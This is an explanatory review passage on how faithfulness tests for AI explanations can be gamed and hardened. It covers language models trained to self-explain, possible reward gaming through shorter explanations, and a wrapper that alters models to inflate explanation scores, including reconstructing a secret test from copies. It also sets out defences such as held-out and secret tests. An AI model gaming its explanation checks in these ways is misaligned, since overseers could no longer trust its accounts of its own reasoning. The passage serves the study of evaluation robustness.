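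Guo and colleagues support the method with a proof that one explanation can be optimal on all ten tests. The proof assumes that some attribution matches the effects of removal as well as possible for every collection of feature groups, but interactions between features can make this impossible. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, features 1 and 2 have the largest effects when removed one at a time, so their combined attribution must be larger than that of features 3 and 4. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score more than removing features 1 and 2 together, which requires the opposite. No attribution can satisfy both requirements, so an explainer trained on all ten tests has to compromise.

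Replacing the model's weights with random ones would also reveal a weakness that the ten tests cannot. DeepFaith's attributions would stay exactly the same, because once trained it never runs the model it explains. This makes it fast, taking 3 milliseconds to explain a photograph on one image network, compared with 121 for LIME. But a lender that updated its credit model would have to retrain the explainer too, or its refusal notices would describe the old model.

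### Training language models to explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and developers have begun to train them to do so more faithfully. This training changes the model as well as its explanations. A common test of faithfulness inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word.

A model can pass this test every time by repeating the whole question in its explanation. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) formally define this weakness as the highest score a model can get when the words it mentions are statistically unrelated to the words that mattered. That score is perfect for the simple test and zero for a test that correlates mentions with influence. The choice of test makes a large difference in practice, since across the 75 models they studied,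 scores on the simple test accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in scores on an earlier correlation test.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reward based on the same idea. A model received the reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or did not mention one that had not. Half the insertions in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would receive the reward only half the time.

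The correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B after training on random inserted words. Cheah and colleagues report higher figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer. But they also give the same two figures for a different training method and task, so one pair is probably a copying error.

The models also did well on datasets not used in training, but the improvement barely carried over to another type of insertion. The best result across types was 0.178, for Llama trained on random words and tested on hints. Qwen showed no comparable transfer, and neither model did when trained on hints and tested on random words.

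Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models did not copy more of the question, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. The record of which insertions mattered came from the models before training, so some of the gain may come from the models' decisions moving closer to that record rather than from better disclosure. In that case, training would have fitted the models to the test, as Hsia and colleagues did on purpose.

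Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained a model on examples instead of with a reward. They redacted each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most lowered the model's confidence, and trained the model to give that word as its explanation. They tested the explanation by checking whether redacting the word changed the prediction. They built similar examples for two other styles of explanation, in which the model itself redacts the text or rewrites it to get a different prediction.

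Training raised the score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. On tweets, the smaller model's score for naming a word rose from 0.120 to 0.300, close to the 0.342 of the constructed explanations. The model had largely learned to imitate occlusion, the explainer that this test defines. Training in one style also improved scores in the others, which suggests some wider benefit, although all three tests measure whether an edit changes the prediction. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations with the wrong number of words from their main comparison, since a model could otherwise raise its score by redacting more of the text.

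### Making tests harder to game

The most direct safeguard for an explainer built to maximise a score is a set of held-out tests that work differently from those used to build it. If the explainer was trained on a deletion test, a second deletion test adds little, while randomising the model's weights, planting known clues and measuring people's decisions each add more.

Keeping the perturbations secret makes it harder to alter a model to fit the test. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper had to learn what the altered texts looked like. If a tester secretly replaced words with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them, the wrapper would have less to recognise. But secrecy fails if outsiders can reconstruct the test. Hsia and colleagues trained four approximate copies of the EVAL-X network from the public method and data, then chose words by majority vote among them. With 50 words chosen this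 way, the real network was right 83 per cent of the time, just enough to pass. A tester therefore needs to keep the design secret as well as the random draws.

Declaring a test in advance stops a lender from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results, but it also means the test can't be kept fully secret. As a compromise, the lender could publish the test's purpose and pass mark while an independent auditor keeps the exact perturbations secret and releases them afterwards.

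Tests that use only real inputs, such as AXE by Rawal and colleagues, protect against the wrapper. AXE predicts the model's output from similar real cases. The wrapper could not raise an AXE score because it leaves the model's outputs on real inputs unchanged. The trick that defeated EVAL-X might still raise the score, because features typical of the predicted label would also help to find cases with the same output.

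Comparing an explanation with randomly chosen words can reveal an inflated score. On Movies, the sum of LIME's two scores was 0.42 higher than that of random words before the wrapper was added, but only 0.05 higher afterwards. However, Hsia and colleagues trained a separate wrapper for each type of explanation and did not test random words on the one trained for LIME. If that wrapper ignored random words, LIME's lead would grow, and the comparison would make its inflated score more convincing.

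Changing the tests regularly makes them harder to prepare for, but also makes scores from different years hard to compare. If the tests come from a public pool, a developer can train on the whole pool, as Guo and colleagues did with a pool of ten. Schuff and colleagues recommend periodically checking scores against human ratings and reporting several scores without averaging them. They propose a leaderboard whose top group contains every undominated system, but acknowledge that a developer can still get into that group by maximising a single score.

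A suite of tests is harder to game than a robustness score alone, because a faithfulness test with a random control would expose a constant explainer. But adding tests helps little if one trick raises all their scores, as the wrapper did with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The best protection is a set of tests with different weaknesses, including at least one that depends on information the developer does not have.

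None of these studies compares the two approaches directly. A fair experiment would train one explainer on a single score and another on a suite of tests, with equal effort, and compare them on tests that neither had used. Guo and colleagues could do this with their method by training one version on a single test and another on all ten, then measuring robustness, recovery of planted clues and people's performance on a real task. Hsia and colleagues showed that developers can alter models to raise explanation scores, but it is unknown how often this happens, either deliberately or as a side effect of training.
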